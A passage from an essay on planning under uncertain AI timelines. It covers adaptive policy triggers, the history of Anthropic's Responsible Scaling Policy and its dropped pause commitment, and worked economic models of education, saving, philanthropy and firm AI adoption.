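3. Choose an act that does well in most of them, and find out what the cases where it does badly have in common.
4. Change the act so that it copes better with those cases, and test it again. If a weakness remains, ask whether those cases are likely enough to justify a different act.

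Lempert and his colleagues tested policies for growth and the environment across different possible futures for the twenty-first century. Fixed policies failed badly in some futures. A policy that set near-term environmental targets, and relaxed them if they proved too expensive, did well in more futures.

In the table, capacity building falls furthest short of the best act when the event comes within three years, because the decision-maker still has to commit once the event is close. Under the fourth step, the decision-maker could add a monitoring team and a trigger for committing quickly. Suppose this raises the payoff for an early event from 50 to 65 and lowers it by 5 in the other two futures. The largest regret then falls from 30 to 15, and committing now is better than this plan only if the chance of an early event is above 0.73.

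The method makes disagreement easier to handle, because people who will never agree on a forecast can often agree on the conditions under which a plan would fail. But it still relies on some implicit probabilities. An analyst who prefers one plan because it fails in 5 per cent of the computer runs, while another fails in 20 per cent, has treated every run as equally likely, and the share of runs with an early event depends on which assumptions she chose to include.

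### When the odds themselves are in doubt

Economists call it ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, when a decision-maker knows only a range of possible probabilities. They often assume that she judges each act by the least favourable probability in the range. *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2007) applies this assumption to a firm that can make an irreversible investment at any time. In their model, ambiguity lowers the value of the right to invest, whereas ordinary risk raises it, but both make the firm wait longer.

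In the McDonald and Siegel example, if profits have no trend, the firm's threshold of 200 is reached once the project would earn 8 a year. If the firm knows only that the trend lies between −4 and +4 per cent a year, and plans for −4, it should wait until the project would earn 11.1. For a project that would now earn 4 a year, planning for −4 also lowers the value of the right to invest from 25 to about 1.

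Jianjun Miao and Neng Wang, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (2011), showed that the effect can go the other way. What matters is whether the decision-maker is more in doubt about what she will get by acting or about what will happen while she waits. The widget factory can illustrate both cases. The firm judges each plan by its worst value within the range:

| What the firm does not know | Build now | Wait a year |
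|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the chance of a price rise is 50%, and the opportunity will not lapse | 300 | 386 |
| The chance of a price rise, which is somewhere from 30 to 70% | 100 | 232 |
| The chance that the opportunity lapses, which is somewhere from 0 to 50% | 300 | 193 |

Doubt about the price increases the advantage of waiting from 86 to 132, whereas doubt about whether the opportunity will last makes building now better than waiting by 107. Disagreement about AI timelines is often doubt about whether an opportunity will last. A cautious person who can commit only before the event, and who has seen credible forecasts that put its chance at 2 per cent and 60 per cent a year, will plan for 60 and hurry. But a cautious student who doubts whether her profession will survive will hold back from committing to it. Uncertainty is therefore not an argument for waiting until someone has specified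 what is unknown.

### Stages, signposts and triggers

Ord compares governments to a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town should prepare for both possibilities instead of picking the forecast it prefers. It needs an evacuation plan, which it can finish within the year, and it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava.

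Engineers who deal with dangers that develop slowly have turned this idea into a planning method called adaptive pathways. The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the British government approved in 2012, protects London from tidal floods. Its planners did not know how far the sea would rise, so they assumed about 90 centimetres by 2100 and checked that the plan could cope with up to 2.7 metres.

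The plan has three stages. Until about 2035 the agency maintains and improves the existing walls and the Thames Barrier. Until about 2050 it renews them and chooses a long-term solution, such as a new barrier further downstream or changes to the current one. It then builds the chosen solution. In the meantime it reserves land so that every option stays possible.

The agency monitors ten measurements, called signposts, to see which future is arriving. They include the sea level, the condition of the walls and the amount of building near the river. A trigger is the value of a signpost at which work on the next step must start. In its 2023 update the agency brought some deadlines forward, including the one for choosing a long-term solution, which moved from 2050 to 2040.

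A trigger has to allow for lead time. Suppose the existing defences can cope with a rise of one metre, the sea is rising by 8 millimetres a year, and a new barrier takes 30 years to plan and build. The sea will rise by 24 centimetres during those 30 years, so work must start when the rise reaches 76 centimetres. If the sea is rising twice as fast, work must start at 52 centimetres.

The same subtraction for AI can give a start date that has already passed. Suppose a parliament wants its licensing law in force before AI can complete software projects that take a skilled person 200 hours, and that the length of project AI can complete doubles every four months. If passing the law and setting up a regulator takes 18 months, that length will double four and a half times before the law is in force. The parliament would therefore need to start when AI can complete projects that take a skilled person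 about 9 hours, a level it had exceeded by March 2026.

If the government has already drafted the bill and hired the inspectors, the remaining steps might take six months, and the parliament can wait until models reach task lengths of 71 hours. This preparation gives the parliament another year of evidence before it decides. Measured task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so it would be safer to start at 30 hours rather than 71.

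Signposts can also mislead. The Thames Barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, far more than in any winter before. Most of the closures were to hold back the tide while the river was in flood after heavy rain, but someone using closures to measure sea level might have concluded that the sea had risen suddenly. A good trigger uses a measurement that would change for only one reason, or several measurements that would not all go wrong together.

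Sarma and colleagues doubt that automatic triggers will work for AI. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance when systems reach them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. AI systems have passed professional examinations and exhausted tests that researchers expected to last for years, and no single result caused a dramatic change in policy. Sarma and colleagues would use indicators to decide when to reassess a plan, without promising a particular response.

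They also advise choosing the signpost to suit the subject. Security measures should respond to what a system can do in the laboratory, before anyone sells it, while help for displaced workers can respond to wages and job losses. But a government needs years to build up retraining programmes and unemployment insurance, so if it waits for job losses before starting, the help will not be ready when workers first need it.

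### Giving up flexibility on purpose

A plan with triggers and reviews preserves flexibility, which can be a disadvantage when other people are watching. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by visibly removing its own options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees this may decide not to attack.

The same can be true of restraint. In Tan's model of a race to deploy AGI, if the prize is 100, each side would hold back if it were sure that the other would. If one side could prove that it had given up the ability to deploy, the other would hold back too. But if the prize were above 457, the other would deploy because it would expect to gain, and the first side would have given up its options for nothing.

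Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made a related argument about governments in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government announces that it will not build flood defences for anyone who builds a house on a flood plain. If people believed it, nobody would build there. But once houses are there, protecting them costs less than letting them flood, so people expect the government to build the defences and they build the houses anyway. The government ends up with houses in the wrong place and a bill for defences, even though it made the best decision at every stage. It would have done better if it had been unable to go back on its announcement.

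Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when the best plan to announce is not the best plan to carry out when the time comes. Giving up an option is worthwhile if doing so changes what others do, or prevents a mistake one can expect to make later, and this benefit outweighs the loss of being able to act on new information. An AI developer's promise to stop at a danger point could do both. Its rivals and staff might behave differently if they believed the promise, and the promise could keep the company from continuing when it is closest to the danger, which is when it will be most tempted to.

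### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-documented test of such a promise is the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic first published in September 2023. Its if-then commitments required the company to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, if a model passed a certain level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help make biological weapons. Anthropic specified the levels for current and next models in detail and left the later ones mostly undefined. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would have to pause.

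Explaining the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped its staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and that other developers would copy the policy. When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic hoped to use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. It also hoped that by the time the safeguards became too hard for one company to implement alone, governments would have seen the danger and would help.

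Some of this happened. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its Level 3 safeguards, which include software that detects and blocks requests for help with biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first policy. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have now done so, and that the frameworks served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

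The promise always had an escape clause, whose history Williams and Freund trace. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that in that event it would make the case to the US government for regulation.

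The list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes smaller changes that also narrowed the policy. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that three months left too little time to improve the tests. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below. In May 2025, the month in which it first applied the Level 3 safeguards, it stopped requiring Level 3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that a few dishonest employees added little to the risk that Level 3 addressed. Each reason is plausible, but when a company relaxes a standard in the month it has to meet it, outsiders cannot tell whether it is correcting the standard or making an excuse.

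On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies, such as maintaining Level 3 safeguards, from what it recommends for the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to promise a high standard and reserve the right to lower it if competitors did not match it. It now promises a lower standard, which it will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

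Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds were ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because better models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic added safeguards of its own on this uncertain evidence, but could not persuade anyone else with it. It also said that American politics had moved towards competitiveness, and that one company might be unable to implement the later safeguards alone. It cites a RAND report that describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

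Another reason applies to triggers in general. Because crossing a higher threshold could have forced the company to pause, the company had an incentive to find that its models had not crossed it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has said he felt this pressure but does not think it led to unreasonable decisions.

Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may be less safe. This is Tan's race from the viewpoint of a developer that expects its rival to deploy. The argument is sound if rivals are close behind and would not slow down, but weak if a pause by the leader would lead others to pause too. No developer has paused long enough to test this.

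Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative about the rewrite. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that a real pause would have warned the world far more strongly than a published report. They also worried that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and that the new commitments still depend largely on Anthropic judging itself. They became more positive after closer study, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would break. They also valued the addition of a published list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months that covers some models not yet on sale.

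Some critics reply that the old promise was stronger than Anthropic now suggests, and that many people had relied on it. Kydland and Prescott's argument partly supports them. If a company can rewrite a promise when keeping it becomes burdensome, the promise changes behaviour only as long as people don't expect the rewrite. Anthropic has now rewritten one, so people have less reason to rely on its next promise.

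The history fits a simple explanation, that a company keeps a voluntary promise while breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it. The Level 3 safeguards were expensive but affordable, and avoiding embarrassment was reason enough for the company to build them. The later levels might have required a pause of years, which no amount of embarrassment would outweigh. If this explanation is right, the mistake in 2023 was to attach the largest response to the vaguest trigger, and to let the company that would have to pay for the response decide whether the trigger had been met.

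Events since the rewrite give some support to the softer approach. One of the new goals was to build an internal system that finds ways around the company's safeguards better than hundreds of outside testers do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The company had chosen a target it thought it could probably reach, so its success shows that modest goals can get work done, but is little evidence of how it would treat a goal that required it to stop.

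The threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to fix a trigger in advance. The rewrite replaced two thresholds with one, and Anthropic has revised the definition twice since. In July 2026 it specified that overall progress must accelerate, so it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools sped up research but other obstacles slowed it by as much. Only months later, it told investors that it might soon meet the threshold.

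Crossing it now commits the company to security projects, closer monitoring and an outside review. The company must delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, or strong evidence that all close competitors have good safeguards that it has not yet matched. In the most likely situation, where close rivals have weaker or unknown safeguards, the policy does not require a delay, although the company says it would strongly consider one. It also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

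Yet on 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next model, though no rule required it to. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company pushed back training by at least six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to the model's release and limits on its use by employees. Both report that the delay could continue if the company is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it.

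The delay counts against the view that a company will slow down only if a promise binds it. But the delay is short, and the company's share price rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened, so it does not show what Anthropic would do if a delay were expensive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, maintains that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Only Anthropic can observe whether the condition for that promise has been met.

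Amodei now wants a law to impose some of the limits that Anthropic could not keep to alone. Nolan reports that Amodei proposes making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait on its own.

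## Individuals: education, careers, savings and giving

A person choosing a degree or career commits years at a time, while a company can try a 14-day wait and drop it if it costs too much. The person therefore has more reason to work out beforehand how a transformative event would affect her plans.

### A course that AI may overtake

Suppose a course costs 100,000, including lost wages, and then raises a person's income by 15,000 a year. At 5 per cent interest, the extra income would be worth 300,000 today, three times the cost, if it lasted for ever, and 257,000 if it lasted for a forty-year career.

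If the event would wipe out the gain, the yearly arrival rate has the same effect as an equal rise in the interest rate. At an arrival rate of 10 per cent, the gain is worth 15,000/(0.05 + 0.10), or 100,000, so the course only breaks even. But if half the gain survives the event, the gain is worth 200,000 at the same arrival rate. The table gives its value at the arrival rates that some of the earlier forecasts imply.

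| Yearly arrival rate | Nothing survives | A fifth survives | Half survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 211,000 | 229,000 | 256,000 |
| 5.6% | 142,000 | 173,000 | 221,000 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 140,000 | 200,000 |
| 31% | 42,000 | 93,000 | 171,000 |

So the share of the gain that survives the event matters as much as when the event comes. If a third survives, that third is worth 100,000, and the course pays for itself however soon the event arrives. A student who spends months comparing AGI forecasts but only an afternoon thinking about her profession would probably do better to divide her time more evenly.

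The gain from a course is the difference between what a student would earn with it and without it. A nursing degree could still be worth having if AI halved nurses' pay but did more damage to the jobs she could get without the degree. Training could also lose all its value in a thriving profession if AI let untrained people do the work equally well. She should ask whether the law requires a qualified person and is likely to keep doing so, whether the work needs manual skill as well as judgement, and whether clients would still pay for a human being.

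Long courses are riskier because the gain starts later. If a student pays the whole cost at the start and none of the gain survives the event, the break-even arrival rate falls from 10 per cent to 5 per cent for a four-year course and 3.8 per cent for a six-year one. Ord's median implies a rate above 3.8 per cent and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply one below it, so their disagreement about dates changes the decision on a six-year course. If half the gain survives, though, even the six-year course is worth at least 112,000 at any arrival rate. These break-even rates are slightly too low, since a student who sees the event coming can leave and save the remaining fees.

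### The fall in computing enrolment

Many American students already seem to have made this kind of judgement. Enrolment in computing courses at US colleges fell in both 2025 and 2026.

Press reports blame the fall in computer science enrolment on AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. The timing fits, but enrolment records don't include students' reasons, and there are other possible causes. Technology companies cut hiring after the pandemic boom, before AI could do much of a programmer's work. Graduate courses rely heavily on foreign students, and the United States tightened its visa rules in 2025. Some students may also have moved to data science degrees, which official statistics can count separately.

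Computing enrolment has also collapsed for reasons unrelated to AI. After the dot-com crash, the number of new computer science majors at American research departments halved between 2000 and 2007, then recovered. Students who avoided the subject in 2005 missed years of strong demand for programmers. AI probably explains much of the current decline, but nobody can work out its share from enrolment counts.

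The counts also don't show that the students are right to switch. If fewer people graduate in computing in 2030, those who do will face less competition, which will support their pay unless AI reduces demand for programmers faster than the supply falls. A student who switches because others are switching has learned little about which careers would survive.

### Careers that take years to pay off

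Ord's argument for slow projects, despite the risk that AI might overtake them, also applies to careers. Even if that risk cuts a five-year project's expected value by 20 to 50 per cent, the project needs to do only 1.25 to 2 times as much good as a quick one to make up for the loss, and he thinks some do 10 or 100 times as much.

His own example is Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. He founded it with the philosopher William MacAskill in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have joined. In his Forethought essay, he estimates that it has had thousands of times the effect his own donations would have had. Most new organisations achieve far less, and successful ones are more likely to be written about, so a person should not assume a multiple of 100 for her own plan. But a multiple of 2 between someone's best and second-best options is common.

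The argument fails if timelines are short enough. If the event would make an unfinished project worthless, a five-year project that does ten times as much good as a quick one is still the better choice as long as the chance of the event is no more than 37 per cent a year. For a project that does 100 times as much good, the limit is 60 per cent. If the chance is in the AI Futures Project's range of 31 to 60 per cent, only exceptional long projects are worth starting.

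Ord concedes that early work on AI safety and governance also has the advantage that few people are doing it yet. Supporters of short horizons put more weight on this. They add that it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's, and that the danger is probably greatest if AI arrives soon. Work aimed at the next few years also tends to remain useful if AI takes longer to arrive, whereas a research field that needs a decade to mature is little help if AI arrives in three years.

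Suppose work with a short horizon is worth 3 if the event comes within five years, when few people have prepared, and 0.5 if it comes later. A five-year project is worth nothing if the event comes early. At Ord's 1 in 5 chance of an early event, the short work is worth 1 on average, so the long project is better if it would be worth more than 1.25 when the event comes later. At even odds, it would have to be worth more than 3.5. Two people who disagree only about the date can therefore give the same graduate opposite advice, and both can be reasoning correctly.

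Ord wants governments and the people working on AI safety to make sure that someone is preparing for each plausible date, while individuals specialise. The hundredth person writing emergency plans for next year probably adds less than the first person working on a treaty that would take ten years. But someone who divides her time between the two may do neither well, so it makes sense for her to look for a neglected timescale that suits her skills.

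Nobody tracks how people's plans are spread across possible arrival dates. Ord thinks the world at large does too little to prepare for early arrival, while specialists in AI risk may be betting on it too heavily, but he admits that he does not know the overall spread. If everyone reads the same forecasts and plans for the same median date, the community will have no hedge against other dates, even though each member has made a sensible choice.

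Long careers remain possible even on the forecasts of people known for short timelines. Ord calculates from the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best known of them, that transformative AI has a 28 per cent chance of arriving in the current US presidential term and a 35 per cent chance in the next, which leaves 37 per cent for later. A career that depends on one administration or one leading company is therefore a narrow bet. Ord suggests that people who take the later dates seriously should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge now, and spend less time following daily AI news.

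### Saving less or saving more

Some people who expect transformative AI see no point in a pension, because they expect to be either rich or dead. Others want to save everything they can before AI makes their labour worthless. Whether expecting transformative AI is a reason to save more or less depends on how much extra savings would be worth to them in each future.

Suppose a person earns 50,000 a year. Suppose also that a given percentage change in income matters equally to her whether she is rich or poor, and that the interest on her savings exactly makes up for waiting.

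| What happens | Her later income | Value of 1 saved, compared with 1 spent now |
|---|---|---|
| Life goes on as before | 50,000 | 1 |
| She becomes ten times richer | 500,000 | 0.1 |
| Humanity dies out | None | 0 |
| AI takes her job | 10,000 | 5 |

Someone who sees a 30 per cent chance of becoming rich and a 10 per cent chance of extinction has reason to save less. But if she also sees more than about a 9 per cent chance that AI will take her job, she has reason to save more overall, because savings are worth five times as much to her when she is poor. People who fear losing their income should therefore usually save more, even if they think wealth or extinction is more likely.

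People who save for their children respond to extinction risk differently from people who save for themselves. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare these groups in a model where people prefer money now to money later only because they might die or humanity might die out. A selfish person discounts the future by the sum of the two risks. Someone who cares equally about all her descendants, in a family of constant size, discounts it only by the extinction risk, because new members replace those who die.

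If a person's annual chance of dying from ordinary causes is 1 per cent and the annual chance of human extinction is 0.5 per cent, her discount rate is about 1.5 per cent if she cares only about herself, and 0.5 per cent if she cares as much about her children's consumption as her own. If she comes to believe that the extinction risk is 2 per cent, the first rate doubles and the second quadruples. The second rises by a larger factor because her children can use her savings if she dies, but not if everyone does. The effect on savings is still modest. With a 2 per cent extinction risk, money that earns 3 per cent above inflation is worth about as much to the family-minded person as money that earns 1 per cent with no such risk.

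Saving also preserves options, because it is easier to spend surplus savings later than to rebuild a pension at fifty after emptying it at thirty. When the forecast is uncertain, an account that allows withdrawals at any time is more suitable than one that locks the money up for thirty years, although tax relief or an employer's contribution may make the locked account worth more.

### What interest rates reveal

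If many people saved less because of AI, there would be less money to lend and interest rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that this should happen whether people expect rapid growth or extinction. They propose using real (after-inflation) interest rates to infer when investors expect transformative AI, the good version of which they define as growth of over 30 per cent a year.

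In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate is the sum of people's impatience, the growth they expect and the yearly risk of extinction. If impatience is 1 per cent, expected growth is 2 per cent and there is no extinction risk, the rate is 3 per cent. If expected growth is 30 per cent instead, the rate is 31 per cent. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from the low rates of the time that either transformative AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it.

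Rates have risen since. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 per cent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He took this as evidence that markets are not strongly confident that explosive growth will come soon, but acknowledged that a rise in growth to 5 per cent would be hard to detect.

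The qualification "strong confidence" matters because a moderate chance of transformation raises long-term rates only a little. Suppose investors think there is a 1 in 5 chance that growth jumps to 30 per cent immediately and a 4 in 5 chance that it never does. In the simple model, this raises the ten-year rate from 3 to about 5.1 per cent but the thirty-year rate only to 3.7 per cent. Repayment would mean almost nothing to a lender who had become enormously rich, so she pays about a fifth less for the bond. Spread over thirty years, that discount adds only 0.7 points a year. A rate of 2.75 per cent is therefore hard to reconcile with a 50 per cent chance of imminent transformation, but it doesn't rule out a chance large enough to matter for someone's plans.

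The rate can also rise for other reasons. Companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and a Reuters column in 2026 suggested that long-term bond markets may be adjusting to that spending. Such borrowing would raise rates even if no investor expected 30 per cent growth.

Later work disputes even the direction of the effect. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth is not a single thing, so expecting more of it need not raise rates as the theory predicts. The economist Caleb Maresca has modelled who would receive the growth and reached opposite answers in two papers.

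*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI takes over all labour and that households receive its wages in proportion to the wealth they hold when it arrives. Each household therefore saves more to get a larger share, but since all of them do it, no one's share grows and all consume less. Owning capital brings a share of the wages and lending does not, so borrowers have to offer much higher interest rates. One-year rates in the model reach 10 to 16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent without this competition.

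In Maresca's later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), safe interest rates fall almost to zero while growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent. Workers who cannot invest in shares fear for their wages and put what they can into safe assets, which pushes down the return on those assets. The extra return on shares over safe assets grows from 6 per cent to over 20. Maresca, quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, sees the two papers as the ends of the range of theoretical possibilities.

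The best direct evidence fits the second paper better. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mostly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

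Yields should have risen if AI news had only made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. In a standard economic model, the average change in yields around a release implies that investors lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi also consider that AI gains may go to wealthy households that save most of them, or may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data, and another study they cite found that yields rose around releases of AI models that anyone can download.

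A person deciding how much to save can therefore learn from interest rates what her savings will earn, but little about when transformative AI might arrive. Maresca's models suggest that someone who fears for her wages should consider which assets she holds as well as how much she saves. Shares would probably protect her better than bonds if AI moved income from workers to owners. But Chow and colleagues warn that the effect of transformative AI on share prices is ambiguous, because the risk of extinction lowers them and higher interest rates reduce the value of future profits.

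### Giving now or later

Donors face a similar choice between giving now and investing to give later. The economist Philip Trammell developed the case for waiting, known as patient philanthropy, around 2020. Most people and governments care less about the future than about the present, and market returns reflect their impatience. Those returns are therefore higher than a donor who cares equally about people at all times would need to justify waiting. She can invest her money while impatient donors fund today's needs, then help more people later.

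Suppose her fund earns 5 per cent a year, and the cost of doing a given amount of good rises by 2 per cent a year as the cheapest opportunities disappear. If the event would make her money useless, waiting a year is better only if the arrival rate is below 2.9 per cent. The experts' forecast of 2.1 per cent is just below that threshold, and Ord's median is above it.

As with the course, much depends on how useful the money would be after the event. At a rate of 5.6 per cent, waiting is still better if money given afterwards would do at least half as much good as money given now. It might do more if the fund owned shares in the companies that profited, or if AI made medical research much cheaper. It would do much less if rapid growth had already ended the poverty she wanted to relieve. At a rate of 31 per cent, waiting is better only if money given afterwards would do at least about 91 per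 cent as much good.

The 2026 dispute over short and broad timelines applies to money as well as careers. A donor who wants to make the arrival of AI safer has to give before it happens, and her money probably does the most good while few others are giving. If people who have grown rich from AI companies start giving on a large scale, the best projects may soon have all the money they can use, which is another reason for a small donor to give early. But a new field can use only so much money well, and hurried grants may go to people who have no good use for them. Ord's reasoning favours funding some slow projects, such as new organisations and the training of students, as well as urgent ones.

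Growiec and Prettner find a further obstacle to giving of this kind. People who accept that humanity may die out care less about later years, so they have less reason to pay for measures that would prevent extinction. For a selfish person whose risk of dying from other causes is 1 per cent a year, permanently cutting the annual extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 4.8 years of life at today's standard of living if the extinction risk was 0.5 per cent. The same cut is worth only 1.1 years if the risk was 2 per cent.

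The paradox disappears if a measure can remove the whole danger, because doing so would be worth 33 years to her in the first case and 67 in the second. It also describes only private incentives, so it is a poor guide for a donor who cares about everyone. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner acting for all of humanity would be justified in spending heavily on AI safety even if the probability of catastrophe were low.

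A donor who cannot decide when to give can commit money now and choose the recipients later. In the United States she can do this through a donor-advised fund, an account from which she can recommend grants but cannot take the money back. This prevents her from later deciding to keep the money, a risk that the calculation for waiting leaves out, and still lets her respond to news. Charities receive nothing until the fund makes a grant, so she needs a trigger here too, such as a date by which she will give the money away or an arrival rate for the event above which she will stop waiting.

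## Firms: adopting AI and building for it

A company can also spend a little on AI now and put off the larger commitment. Much of what companies do with AI commits them to very little. If staff use a chatbot on a monthly subscription, their employer can cancel it or change supplier. The valuation method in *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* (Kurz, Stricker and colleagues, 2026) gives such use no option value because it creates no switching costs. A company starts to incur costs it cannot recover when it rebuilds its work around AI. According to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, firms adopting AI divert substantial resources to reorganisation, data and integration, which can raise their costs for a while before the benefits arrive.

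### Deploy, pilot or wait

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari 2026) examines whether a company should make that larger investment while AI models are improving quickly. In its two-period model, the company can deploy a full system now, run a pilot, or wait until the next period, when it will see how good the new AI models are.

In each period a working system earns *k* × *m*. Here *m* is the quality of the models on the market and *k* is the company's own ability to use them, which includes usable data, trained staff and an understanding of its own processes. Better models raise *m* for everyone, but a company can raise *k* only by working at it. Write m₀ for the quality of today's models, M for next period's, which is uncertain, and μ for the average of M. Full deployment costs I, which the company cannot recover, and δ is today's value of one unit received next period. Leaving out a factor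 for the size of the business, the three choices are worth:

- Deploy now: k₀m₀ − I + δ(k₀ + d)[m₀ + ρ(μ − m₀)]
- Pilot: −p + δE[max((k₀ + ℓ)M − I, 0)]
- Wait: δE[max(k₀M − I, 0)]

E means the average over the possible values of M. The "max" appears because a company that has held back will deploy next period only if it expects a profit. Deploying raises the company's ability by d. A pilot raises it by ℓ, but costs p and earns nothing.

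The most important term is ρ, the share of next period's improvement that a system installed today can use without the company paying for installation again. If ρ is 1, the company gets the full improvement by swapping in the new model, and if ρ is 0, it gets none. ρ will be low if a company builds its software and checks around the quirks of one supplier's model, and higher if it keeps its data, tests and controls separate from the model.

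If each unit in Tewari's illustrative example stands for $1 million, full deployment costs $2 million and a pilot costs $120,000. Today's models, with quality 1, would earn the company $800,000 a period, so its ability, k₀, is 0.8. Deployment would raise that ability to 1.0, and a pilot would raise it to 1.2. Tewari expects quality to rise to 1.8 on average, and δ is 0.95.

If a system installed today captured 20 per cent of the improvement, it would work next period as if quality had risen only to 1.16. It would then earn $1.16 million, worth $1.102 million today. Adding this period's $800,000 and subtracting the $2 million cost leaves a loss of $98,000. If the system captured 80 per cent, deploying it would yield a net gain of $358,000.

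A company that waits will deploy next period only if quality reaches 2.5, because 0.8 × 2.5 just covers the cost of 2. After a pilot it needs only 1.67. Under the distribution Tewari uses, the chance of reaching 2.5 is about 5 per cent and the chance of reaching 1.67 is about 57 per cent. This is why the pilot is worth so much more than waiting:

| Average quality of next period's models | Share of the improvement captured | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
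|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −$98,000 | $117,000 | $14,000 |
| 1.8 | 80% | $358,000 | $117,000 | $14,000 |
| 2.4 | 20% | $16,000 | $726,000 | $160,000 |
| 2.4 | 90% | $947,000 | $726,000 | $160,000 |

When the average is 1.8, deploying now is best if the system would capture more than 48 per cent of the improvement. Below that, the company should run the pilot.

### How faster progress can be a reason to wait

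If the average rises from 1.8 to 2.4, a system that captures 20 per cent of the improvement gains $114,000 in value. Waiting gains $146,000 and the pilot gains $609,000. Better models next period make AI more valuable to the company, but most of that extra value goes to companies that have not yet installed anything. (The range of outcomes also widens in Tewari's second case, which helps the pilot and waiting. Deploying now depends only on the average.)

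According to Tewari, a small improvement in next period's models favours waiting over deploying exactly when k₀, multiplied by the chance that a waiting company will deploy, is greater than ρ(k₀ + d). In the example, with ρ at 20 per cent, that chance must be above 25 per cent. When the average is 1.8, the chance is about 5 per cent, so slightly faster progress favours deploying over waiting, though it favours the pilot over both. When the average is 2.4, the chance is about 35 per cent, and faster progress favours waiting over deploying. If ρ is 80 per cent or more, faster progress never favours waiting over deploying. A manager who argues that AI is improving too fast to commit, or too fast to hold back, therefore needs an estimate of ρ.

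A pilot is better than waiting if it adds more to the value of next period's decision than it costs. In the example it adds $223,000, almost twice its cost. If the company learned half as much, the pilot would add only about $62,000 and would not be worth running. The lessons that count are those that still apply after a change of model, such as which cases need human judgement, how to measure output quality, and whether staff will change how they work. A company may learn almost none of this from a polished demonstration on one model's current interface. Tewari also advises deciding in advance which result would lead to full deployment and which would end the project, since a pilot without these criteria can become a permanent expense.

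A weakness of the example is its assumption that the company learns twice as much from the pilot as from full deployment. Tewari concedes that deployment may be more instructive, because it exposes the company to real conditions. If the company learned equally from both, deploying with ρ at 20 per cent would be worth $122,000, slightly more than the pilot. The advice to pilot early and commit late therefore depends on a carefully designed pilot, and many pilots avoid the awkward cases from which a company would learn most.

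Tewari leaves out several things that could change the answer:

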